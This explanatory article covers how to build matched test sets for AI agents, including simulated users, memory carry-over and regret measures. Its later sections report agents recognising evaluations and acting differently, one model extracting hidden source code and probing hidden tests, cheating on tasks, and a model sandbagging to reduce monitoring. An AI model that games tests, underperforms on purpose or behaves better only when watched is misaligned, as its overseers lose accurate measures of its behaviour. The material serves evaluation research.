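ordinary regret = maxₐ Σuₜ(a₁,…,aₜ₋₁,a) − Σuₜ(a₁,…,aₜ),

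policy regret = maxₐ Σuₜ(a,…,a) − Σuₜ(a₁,…,aₜ).

Ordinary regret changes the player's current move but keeps the history fixed, so the opponent still reacts to the moves the player actually made. Policy regret changes the history too, so the opponent reacts to the alternative moves.

For the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Its actual score is 104.
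2. With the history unchanged, tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and defects in the other 99. Cooperating against those moves would earn 3 + 99 × 0 = 3 points and defecting earns 104, so ordinary regret is 104 − 104 = 0.
3. If the agent had really cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300. Policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

The agent that always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 500 − 300 = 200 and a policy regret of 0. The defector therefore does better on ordinary regret, and the cooperator does better on policy regret. An evaluator who grades a transcript step by step, checking whether another action would have been better given the history, is measuring much the same thing as ordinary regret and would find no fault with any of the defector's 100 moves.

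The first term of policy regret is the same for every agent that faces the same opponent, so the difference between two agents' policy regrets equals the difference between their live scores, here 196 points. But the first term of ordinary regret depends on the agent's own moves, so an agent can lower its regret by choosing moves that reduce the alternatives' scores.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also prove that no player can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent with a long memory. If the player opens with a particular move, the player loses 1 point in every later round, whatever it does. A player that opens with this move half the time loses an average of 49.5 points over 100 rounds, but would have lost nothing by always opening with a different move. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no later move changes its losses.

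If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, as tit-for-tat remembers one, a player can learn how it reacts by repeating each move for more rounds than that. An evaluator could test two agents in turn against such an opponent, with enough neutral rounds in between for it to forget the first agent. If the opponent's memory has no limit, each agent needs a fresh copy of the opponent.

Low ordinary regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues describe a game in which repeating a move earns half a point per round. Switching after two identical moves earns a full point, but the next round earns nothing. In the long run, no strategy beats repeating one move, yet its ordinary regret over 100 rounds is about 50, because switching always looks better when the history is held fixed. Any strategy with low ordinary regret in this game must score badly and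 so have high policy regret.

They also show that the conflict disappears if both players use learning methods that have low ordinary regret and change their behaviour only gradually. Both kinds of regret then stay low compared with the number of rounds. Tit-for-tat isn't such a method, since one defection completely changes its next move.

### Simulated users change the score

A recorded customer can't answer a new agent's questions, so many tests use a language model to play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer talks to the agent, following written instructions such as "change your flight booking". The benchmark then checks whether the agent made the right changes in a database.

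Three studies from 2026 held the agent constant and changed only the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tried four simulated users on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. Jain and Sandhu used 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench that covers more kinds of business.

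| Study | Agent | Success with simulated users | Success with people on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.0% to 75.9% | – |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | 64.4% to 79.6% | – |

If an evaluator tested agents A and B with different simulated users, their scores could differ by 15 points even if the agents were identical. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, names the simulated user behind its main results and reports a separate test of how much that choice affects them. Without this information, readers can't tell whether two published scores are comparable.

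Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulated customers being too cooperative. The models tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained about mistakes. People were less polite and sent more short messages (29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's). Models trained to imitate users led to lower success rates than people did, but the researchers think this is because those models followed the task instructions poorly. The people were also playing roles, so real customers might behave differently from both.

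A cooperative simulated user can also hide a real difference between two agents. Jain and Sandhu found one that gave its name and phone number in its first message, before the agent asked for anything. An agent that forgets to ask for identification would do as well with this user as one that remembers. Giving away information too early was the most common fault among their simulated users, but it changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average. It also led the agent to make about one fewer tool call in successful episodes, so the test had become easier in a way that the success rate alone wouldn't show.

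Task difficulty measured with simulated users may not hold for people either. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks that covered the full range of simulated success rates and gave them to people from four countries. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

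The researchers conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because they sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time.

An agent's success rate also depends on who uses it. The same agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. If agent A mostly served the first group and agent B the second, the difference in users alone could produce an 11-point gap. An evaluator who tests with people should therefore assign them to agents at random, within each group if possible.

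### When the simulated user favours one agent

Giving both agents the same simulated user solves part of the problem. A's lead doesn't change if the simulated user raises both scores equally, but if it raises A's score by 10 points and B's by 4, A's lead is 6 points too large.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied how such favouritism can arise when evaluators replay real sessions. In their 351 sessions, people worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. A new agent may produce different work, so the recording doesn't determine what the person should say to it. Each replay therefore starts with the original request and files and then runs live, with a language model playing the user, guided by a profile of that person's goal, requirements and manner.

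The profile is a result of the earlier episode, though it looks like a starting condition, so it can carry the effects of the old agent's mistakes into the new episode. If the old agent did poor work, the person probably complained, and the profile may describe someone who always complains. The new agent then faces criticism even when its work meets the requirements.

The researchers introduced this fault deliberately and measured how closely the ranking of agents based on simulated users' reactions matched the ranking based on real users' reactions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the fault lowered agreement by 0.06. A second fault, telling the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, lowered it by 0.04. Both average effects are small, but the second fault directly favours one agent, and none of the quality checks adapted from three earlier projects detected it.

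Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulated users and found that the one that behaved most like the original users did not best reproduce the reference ranking of agents. An evaluator could repeat the comparison with several simulated users and see whether the same agent wins each time. Even if it does, a different agent might win with real people, because the simulated users may share the same faults. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain.

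### Carry-over from one episode to the next

An agent can also affect its own later episodes by storing notes and files or by updating its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Evaluators can delete the notes and files, but they need a saved copy of the earlier model to undo a weight update.

With carry-over, an agent's expected score on an episode depends on the episodes before it, so two sets can match task by task and still be unequal. Suppose set 1 contains ten kinds of task, each appearing twice with different details, and set 2 contains twenty kinds, each appearing once. Reference agents without memory solve half of the tasks in both sets. An agent that keeps notes also solves half of the tasks of a kind it hasn't seen, but it solves 80% when a kind returns. It scores

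(10 × 50% + 10 × 80%)/20 = 65%

on set 1 and 50% on set 2. The evaluator would need to match the number of repeats as well as the difficulty of each task.

Task order can affect results even when agents get the same tasks. Suppose an agent that solves an easy task learns a trick that raises its success rate on a related hard task from 30% to 60%. If one copy of the agent gets the easy task first and another gets the hard task first, their success rates on the hard task will differ by 30 points. A paired comparison of agents with memory therefore requires the same tasks in the same order.

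### Memory controls in Continual-ARC

Lenton and colleagues built Continual-ARC, a stream of puzzles. In its main version, each of 25 rules appears eight times, each time in a new puzzle, with other rules in between. The agent has a budget of 16 points per puzzle and can submit answers or ask for worked examples. Each wrong answer or example uses 1 point, and failing the puzzle uses all 16. The score is the share of the budget used, so lower is better.

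The first control is the reset run, by the copy of the agent whose memory the researchers erase before every puzzle. If U₀ is the share of the budget used in the reset run and U is the share used with memory, the saving is

S = (U₀ − U)/U₀.

For example, if an agent uses 40% of the budget without memory and 30% with it, memory cuts the agent's use by a quarter.

On the stream itself, even a perfect memory can't help the first time a rule appears. Lenton and colleagues therefore divide the agent's saving on the stream by the largest saving memory could produce. If the reset run uses 40% of the budget on every puzzle, an agent with perfect memory would use 40% on the first of a rule's eight puzzles and nothing on the rest, for an average of 5%. The largest possible saving is then 35 percentage points, so an agent that averages 30% has achieved 10/35, or 29%, of it.

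The second control is a pair of tests after the stream. One has 100 new puzzles that use the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The researchers save the agent's state at the end of the stream and start every test puzzle from that state, so nothing the agent learns from one puzzle can affect another and their order doesn't matter. They run each test four times with memory and four times without, to reduce the effect of chance.

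| What the agent keeps | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B: its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: worked examples it has paid for | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: updated weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: notes, with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

Stored examples save money on familiar rules because the agent doesn't have to buy them again, and it can reuse them without understanding the rule. The test on unfamiliar rules separates this kind of memory from a more general improvement. Only the updated weights produced a clear saving on that test. GLM saved 7%, but the interval runs from −2% to 16%, which includes zero.

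These results don't show that updating weights is always better than keeping notes. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate GLM, a stronger model that had expert guidance. Part of what Qwen learned was how to use its harness. Before training, it solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the harness but 31 in a simpler setup without one.

The effect of notes also depends on whether the agent sees them again. Without expert guidance, GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness showed only six notes at a time and chose them before receiving the next task. GLM saw the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. With fewer rules in the stream, the same agent might have seemed to remember much better.

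Percentage savings can also mislead. An agent that goes from using 2% of the budget to 1% halves its use, while one that goes from 100% to 90% cuts its use by only a tenth but saves ten times as much of the budget. An evaluator should therefore report the budget used with and without memory as well as the percentage saving.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The first remedy is to match episodes on their starting conditions, such as the opening request, the files, the database state and the rules that govern the user. The evaluator then lets each episode run and treats whatever follows as part of the result. This prevents the agents' actions from affecting the match, but episodes that start alike can still turn out very differently by chance, so each starting condition may need several runs.

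To compare how agents handle a later stage of an episode, the evaluator can pause the episode, copy the whole environment, and let both agents continue from the same point. The copy has to include any opponent or simulated user, with its memory. This method isn't possible with people or in physical trials.

The choice of saved states can favour one agent. If A is good at asking the right questions early, a branch that starts after A's questions lets B benefit from them. The evaluator can take half of the states from each agent's episodes and report the two halves separately. The time of the branch also affects how hard the sampled requests are. In the customer-service example, the strong agent finishes every easy request in three turns, so any state saved after its fifth turn comes from a hard request. States saved at the same point in the weak agent's episodes come from both easy and hard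 requests.

Resetting memory before every episode removes carry-over if the evaluator restores all files, caches and weights, and anything the agent changed outside its own memory. But the evaluation then measures how the agent performs without memory of earlier episodes. People can't forget an earlier episode, so each person should do a given task only once. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a different group of people for each of three rounds of the same tasks.

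Randomising the order prevents either agent from getting a better order on average, but it doesn't remove carry-over. In the example with the trick, the easy task would come first half the time, and the agent's success on the hard task would average 45%, although its chance of success is not 45% in either order. If A and B get separate random orders, chance differences between their orders also add to the error. It is better to draw several orders and give each one to a fresh copy of each agent.

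When the evaluator wants to measure learning, the unit of comparison is the whole sequence of tasks. Each agent gets one score per sequence, and the evaluator matches sets of sequences with similar difficulty, repeats and gaps between repeats. Tasks within a sequence aren't independent, because one early success or bad note can affect many later tasks.

Suppose an agent runs 10 sequences of 20 tasks and solves about half of them, and the correlation between its results on any two tasks in the same sequence is 0.2. The variance of its average score is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for 200 independent tasks. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 7.7 percentage points, and the 200 tasks give as much information as about 42 independent ones.

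Running more sequences is expensive, but a benchmark with a single fixed sequence can't show how much the result depends on that sequence. Continual-ARC gives every agent the same puzzles in the same order, so the comparison is paired. Its published intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between orders, because all the results for each version of the benchmark come from one order. Lenton and colleagues' program can generate other sequences, and running the agents on several of them would show whether the same agent still learns more when the tasks arrive in a different order.

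## Agents that recognise or exploit the test

An agent that recognises what kind of episode it is in and changes its behaviour accordingly can score differently on two matched sets, even though the tasks are equally hard. This can happen even if the agent doesn't change its episodes or learn from earlier ones.

Suppose a public test (set 1) and its private replacement (set 2) are equally difficult. An agent scores h on episodes that it takes for the public test and l on all others. It takes a share q₁ of the episodes in set 1 for the public test, and a share q₂ of those in set 2. Its expected scores are q₁h + (1 − q₁)l on set 1 and q₂h + (1 − q₂)l on set 2, so the gap is

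(q₁ − q₂)(h − l).

With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.3, h = 90% and l = 60%, the agent scores 84% on set 1 and 69% on set 2, a gap of 15 points due to recognition alone.

If the agent recognises every public episode but behaves the same way everywhere, h equals l and there is no gap. There is also no gap if it behaves very differently in episodes that look public to it, but those episodes are equally common in both sets. Randomly dividing one pool of secret tasks makes q₁ and q₂ equal on average, which is another advantage of random assignment.

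### The largest gap a classifier allows

The agent guesses where episodes come from with a balanced accuracy of ½(q₁ + 1 − q₂), which is 0.75 in the example, so q₁ − q₂ is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The classifier test, in which a program tries to tell the two sets apart, can therefore give an upper bound on how far any agent's scores could diverge.

An agent's score on an episode can be used to guess which of the two sets the episode came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.7 counts as guessing "set 1" 70% of the time. The balanced accuracy of this classifier is ½ + (m₁ − m₂)/2, where m₁ and m₂ are the agent's expected scores on the two sets. If no classifier exceeds a balanced accuracy of b, the two expected scores therefore can't differ by more than 2b − 1.

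If b is 0.6, no agent's expected scores on the two sets can differ by more than 20 points. An agent reaches this limit if it uses the best classifier, scores 1 whenever the classifier predicts set 1, and scores 0 otherwise. Most agents vary less than that. If an agent's expected score always stays between l and h, the limit shrinks to (2b − 1)(h − l), or 6 points for an agent that stays between 60% and 90%.

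The limit holds only if no possible classifier exceeds b, so one unsuccessful classifier doesn't establish it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, show how much the choice of classifier matters. They gave language models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from. A researcher who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise these benchmarks.

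The classifier also needs access to everything the agent can observe. A classifier that reads only the task description can't detect that the files in one set all have the same creation date, but an agent that can list the files might notice.

An agent that keeps its memory can also combine evidence across episodes. Suppose it guesses which set each episode comes from and is right 60% of the time in both sets. If it knows that all its episodes come from the same set and its errors are independent, it can go by the majority of its guesses. The majority is right about 85% of the time after 25 episodes and about 98% after 101. An agent that used the majority to choose between scoring full marks and zero could show a gap of 69 points after 25 episodes, compared with a limit of 20 for a single episode. Erasing the agent's memory between episodes prevents this. Otherwise, the evaluator has to apply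 the classifier test to whole sequences of episodes.

The limit is useless if an agent has memorised the tasks. An agent that has trained on every task in set 1 can identify each one individually, so its balanced accuracy could be 1 and the limit 100 points. The classifier test wouldn't reveal this, because the program has to classify tasks it hasn't seen. If an evaluator divides a pool at random and publishes one half, the program will do no better than chance on unseen tasks from the two halves, while an agent that has memorised the published half may solve all of it. For the same reason, a program's failure to tell GSM8k from GSM1k wouldn't rule out contamination.

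### Evidence that models recognise tests

Most research is on whether models can tell tests from real use, not whether they can tell one test from another. The results matter for matched sets when one set comes from real use or looks more artificial than the other.

Li and colleagues trace the first reports of a model recognising a test to Claude 3 Opus, which speculated during a test that someone had inserted a sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Anthropic found that how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

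Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to compare models. Each of 12 models answered up to five questions about every transcript, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's rating. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The formula for the largest gap uses balanced accuracy, so these AUROC scores can't go directly into it.

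Some of this apparent recognition may be a response to writing style. In a separate experiment, all six models rated transcripts from real use of Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than transcripts from real use of other models. Differences between the source models explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. An evaluator who compares test transcripts from one model with real transcripts from another could mistake a difference between the models for recognition of the test.

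A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition inside six models with public weights. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference between the two as a direction in the model's activity to classify other prompts. At the best layer of each model, this direction separated real users' prompts from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

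Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions showed no sign that the model suspected a test. The internal measure hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model. Someone who reads only a model's answers can therefore miss much of what it recognises. But the internal measure also has a weakness, because real users' prompts and honesty questions also differ in subject and style.

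Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe the same problem. Anthropic found significantly more stated recognition of tests in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, it reports significant rates of test recognition and of reasoning about grading, which the model did not always put into words.

Agents can recognise a test more easily when it is built from many similar episodes. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of safety tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios, and the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic assumed that it also recognised the test in runs where it did not write this. Expanding a small set of tasks with variants may therefore match difficulty more closely but make the set easier to recognise.

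### What models do when they suspect a test

Recognising a test can raise or lower an agent's score. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests in which language models controlled a simulated robot and received hazardous instructions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an especially obvious hazard could both arouse suspicion and make the model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a test, but decided that the test probably required it to pour a substance, and poured it.

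According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

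The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred its purpose, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for such instructions. The researchers matched the test and real episodes only approximately, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

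A more direct way to measure the effect is to change only what the agent believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an opportunity to cheat and added one line telling the agent that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Cheating rate | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
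| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference | 23 points | 46 points |

The newer model's lead is twice as large when the prompt mentions a benchmark, even though both models face the same task in each column. Pairing the episodes therefore doesn't remove the effect of recognition from a comparison. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one environment, and because peralice picked the line that had the most telling effect in an earlier experiment.

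An evaluator could check matched sets the same way, adding the line to a random half of runs to estimate h − l and asking copies of the agent where the episodes come from to estimate q₁ and q₂. If the score is the share of runs without cheating, h − l is 27 points for Fable 5.2 and 4 points for Fable 5.1. If q₁ and q₂ differ by 0.2, recognition would add 5.4 points to Fable 5.2's gap between the sets and 0.8 points to Fable 5.1's. These figures are rough, because an explicit statement may affect a model differently from its own suspicion, and Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

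Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress its recognition that it is being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. This may mean that Opus 4.6 behaves better in tests than in real use. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it identifies attempts at misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also help it resist misuse in real use.

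Published figures often leave out the size and direction of the effect. Anthropic says that recognition and reasoning about grading appeared to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reports that internal evidence connected recognition to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema points out that the system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the scores for the effect.

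### Deliberate underperformance

An agent may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses the possibility that people might instruct a model to sandbag, or that the model might choose to, for example to make its deployment more likely or to reduce monitoring.

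In the formula, h is then lower than l. If set 1 looks more like a test of dangerous abilities than set 2, the agent will score lower on set 1 even though the sets are equally difficult. A reference agent that sandbags would also distort the matching. Tasks on which it holds back will look harder than they are, so the evaluator may match them with tasks that really are hard.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no sandbagging. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its visible reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sandbagging in its transcripts is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model without these skills.

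### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's score

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the way a test awards points. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of its software tasks by how long they take people, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

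METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
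|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR gave Sol more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Estimates of 71 and 270 hours are therefore extrapolations far beyond the longest tasks. Excluding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

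The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose agent A passes 50% of its tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest, while agent B passes 58% honestly and never cheats.

| Rule for cheating runs | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 58% | B by 8 points |
| Leave out | 62.5% | 58% | A by 4.5 points |
| Count as successes | 70% | 58% | A by 12 points |

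Counting cheating as failure is the best default when the evaluator wants to know how often an agent does the work as instructed. It can underestimate ability, because A might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success measures how often A can satisfy the scoring program, which may have little to do with the task. Leaving out runs with cheating selects episodes by the agent's behaviour, which carries the same risk of bias as leaving out crashed runs. The evaluator should choose the rule in advance and report the results under the other rules too, as METR did.

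Human completion time also can't show whether two sets offer equal opportunities to cheat, since people were timed while doing the work properly. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks honestly and exploits every flawed scoring program it finds. Set 1 has such a flaw in 30 of its 100 tasks, and set 2 has one in 10 of its 100. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the agent scores 65% on set 1 and 55% on set 2, even when the sets match perfectly on completion time.

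METR believes the instructions and the harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so they should be the same in both sets. Fixing the scoring programs before the test is better still, because it removes both agents' opportunity to cheat.

### The best of many submissions

Developers can adapt to a test even if their agents don't recognise it. Chollet and colleagues point out that the four original ARC-AGI competitions gave developers roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, so developers could keep the changes that raised their scores without ever seeing a task.

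Some of the gain would be luck. Suppose 100 independent submissions each have a 50% chance of solving any given task in a set of 100. The standard deviation of one submission's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best submission scores about 62.5%. On a new set of equally difficult tasks, it would score 50% on average.

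Comparing this old winner's 62.5% with a new agent's single result on a matched set gives the old winner a 12.5-point advantage, even if the match is perfect. This is another case of regression to the mean, because the evaluator reports the same measurement that was used to select the agent.

Real submissions often resemble one another, which reduces the advantage. If any two submissions' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.6, the best of 100 gains about 8 points. But developers can also accumulate small lucky gains by keeping each change that happens to raise the score and building the next submission on it.

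Limiting feedback helps only modestly. In the independent case, the best of 100 submissions gains 12.5 points from luck, and the best of 10 still gains 7.7. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve this gain, and scoring the chosen submission on fresh tasks would remove it.

The 2025 ARC Prize competition used separate tasks for feedback and final scoring. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, received feedback on 120 semi-private tasks, and got their final scores from another 120. A team that chose a submission because it scored well by luck on the feedback tasks would lose that advantage in the final scoring. But the winning score of 24% was the highest of many, so the winner would probably score slightly lower on a new test.

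### Transcript review and fresh tasks

Transcript review works best against exploitation, because an agent that reads a hidden file or finds a leaked answer leaves evidence. Anthropic corrected two scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, after an improved review flagged more runs that had reached answers in unintended ways. In one configuration, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In another, it blocked the leaked sources and reran 11 flagged problems. The agent solved eight of them again, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

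Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the second score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so rerunning an episode without the leak is fairer than assuming that the agent would have failed. The original review had also missed some of these runs, so a clean review doesn't prove that an agent followed the rules. Recognition is even harder to find because it may leave no visible evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring, therefore treats stated recognition as a lower bound on how often it occurs.

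Agents are less likely to recognise a more realistic episode as a test, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. Agents can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations if its simulated tools reply inconsistently. An evaluator should therefore measure recognition with the agents being compared, since older reference agents may have missed clues that the new ones notice.

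Fresh private tasks prevent agents from memorising answers, but they can't prevent developers from preparing for that type of task. If the public and private tasks are alike, a developer can generate a huge number of similar ones and train on them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues believe this has happened with the first two ARC tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, they cite Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct colours for ARC's numbered cells although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They can't say how much this familiarity raised its score.

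### ARC-AGI-3's unmatched public set

ARC-AGI-2's designers matched its public and private task sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. The drawback is that this similarity makes practice on the public tasks more useful for the private ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games, chose not to match the sets. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 25 public games are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones and don't represent their full range of rules. The private games are divided equally between a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for the competition.

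An experiment with specialised harnesses supports this choice. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A high score on familiar games can therefore be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones, even within the public set.

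ARC Prize doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard. It has also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which shows that a public score alone proves little. However, outside researchers can't use the public games to estimate how their agents would do on the private ones. They also can't treat a drop from public to private scores as a sign of memorisation, as they might with matched sets, because the private games are harder anyway.

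Official comparisons of models don't need the public and private sets to match, since every model plays the same semi-private games. But testing commercial models means sending those games to outside companies' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. If ARC Prize replaces the games, it will have to match the new ones to the old private set before anyone can compare scores across the two. To do that, it will need to measure the difficulty of the private games, because the public games can't substitute for them.
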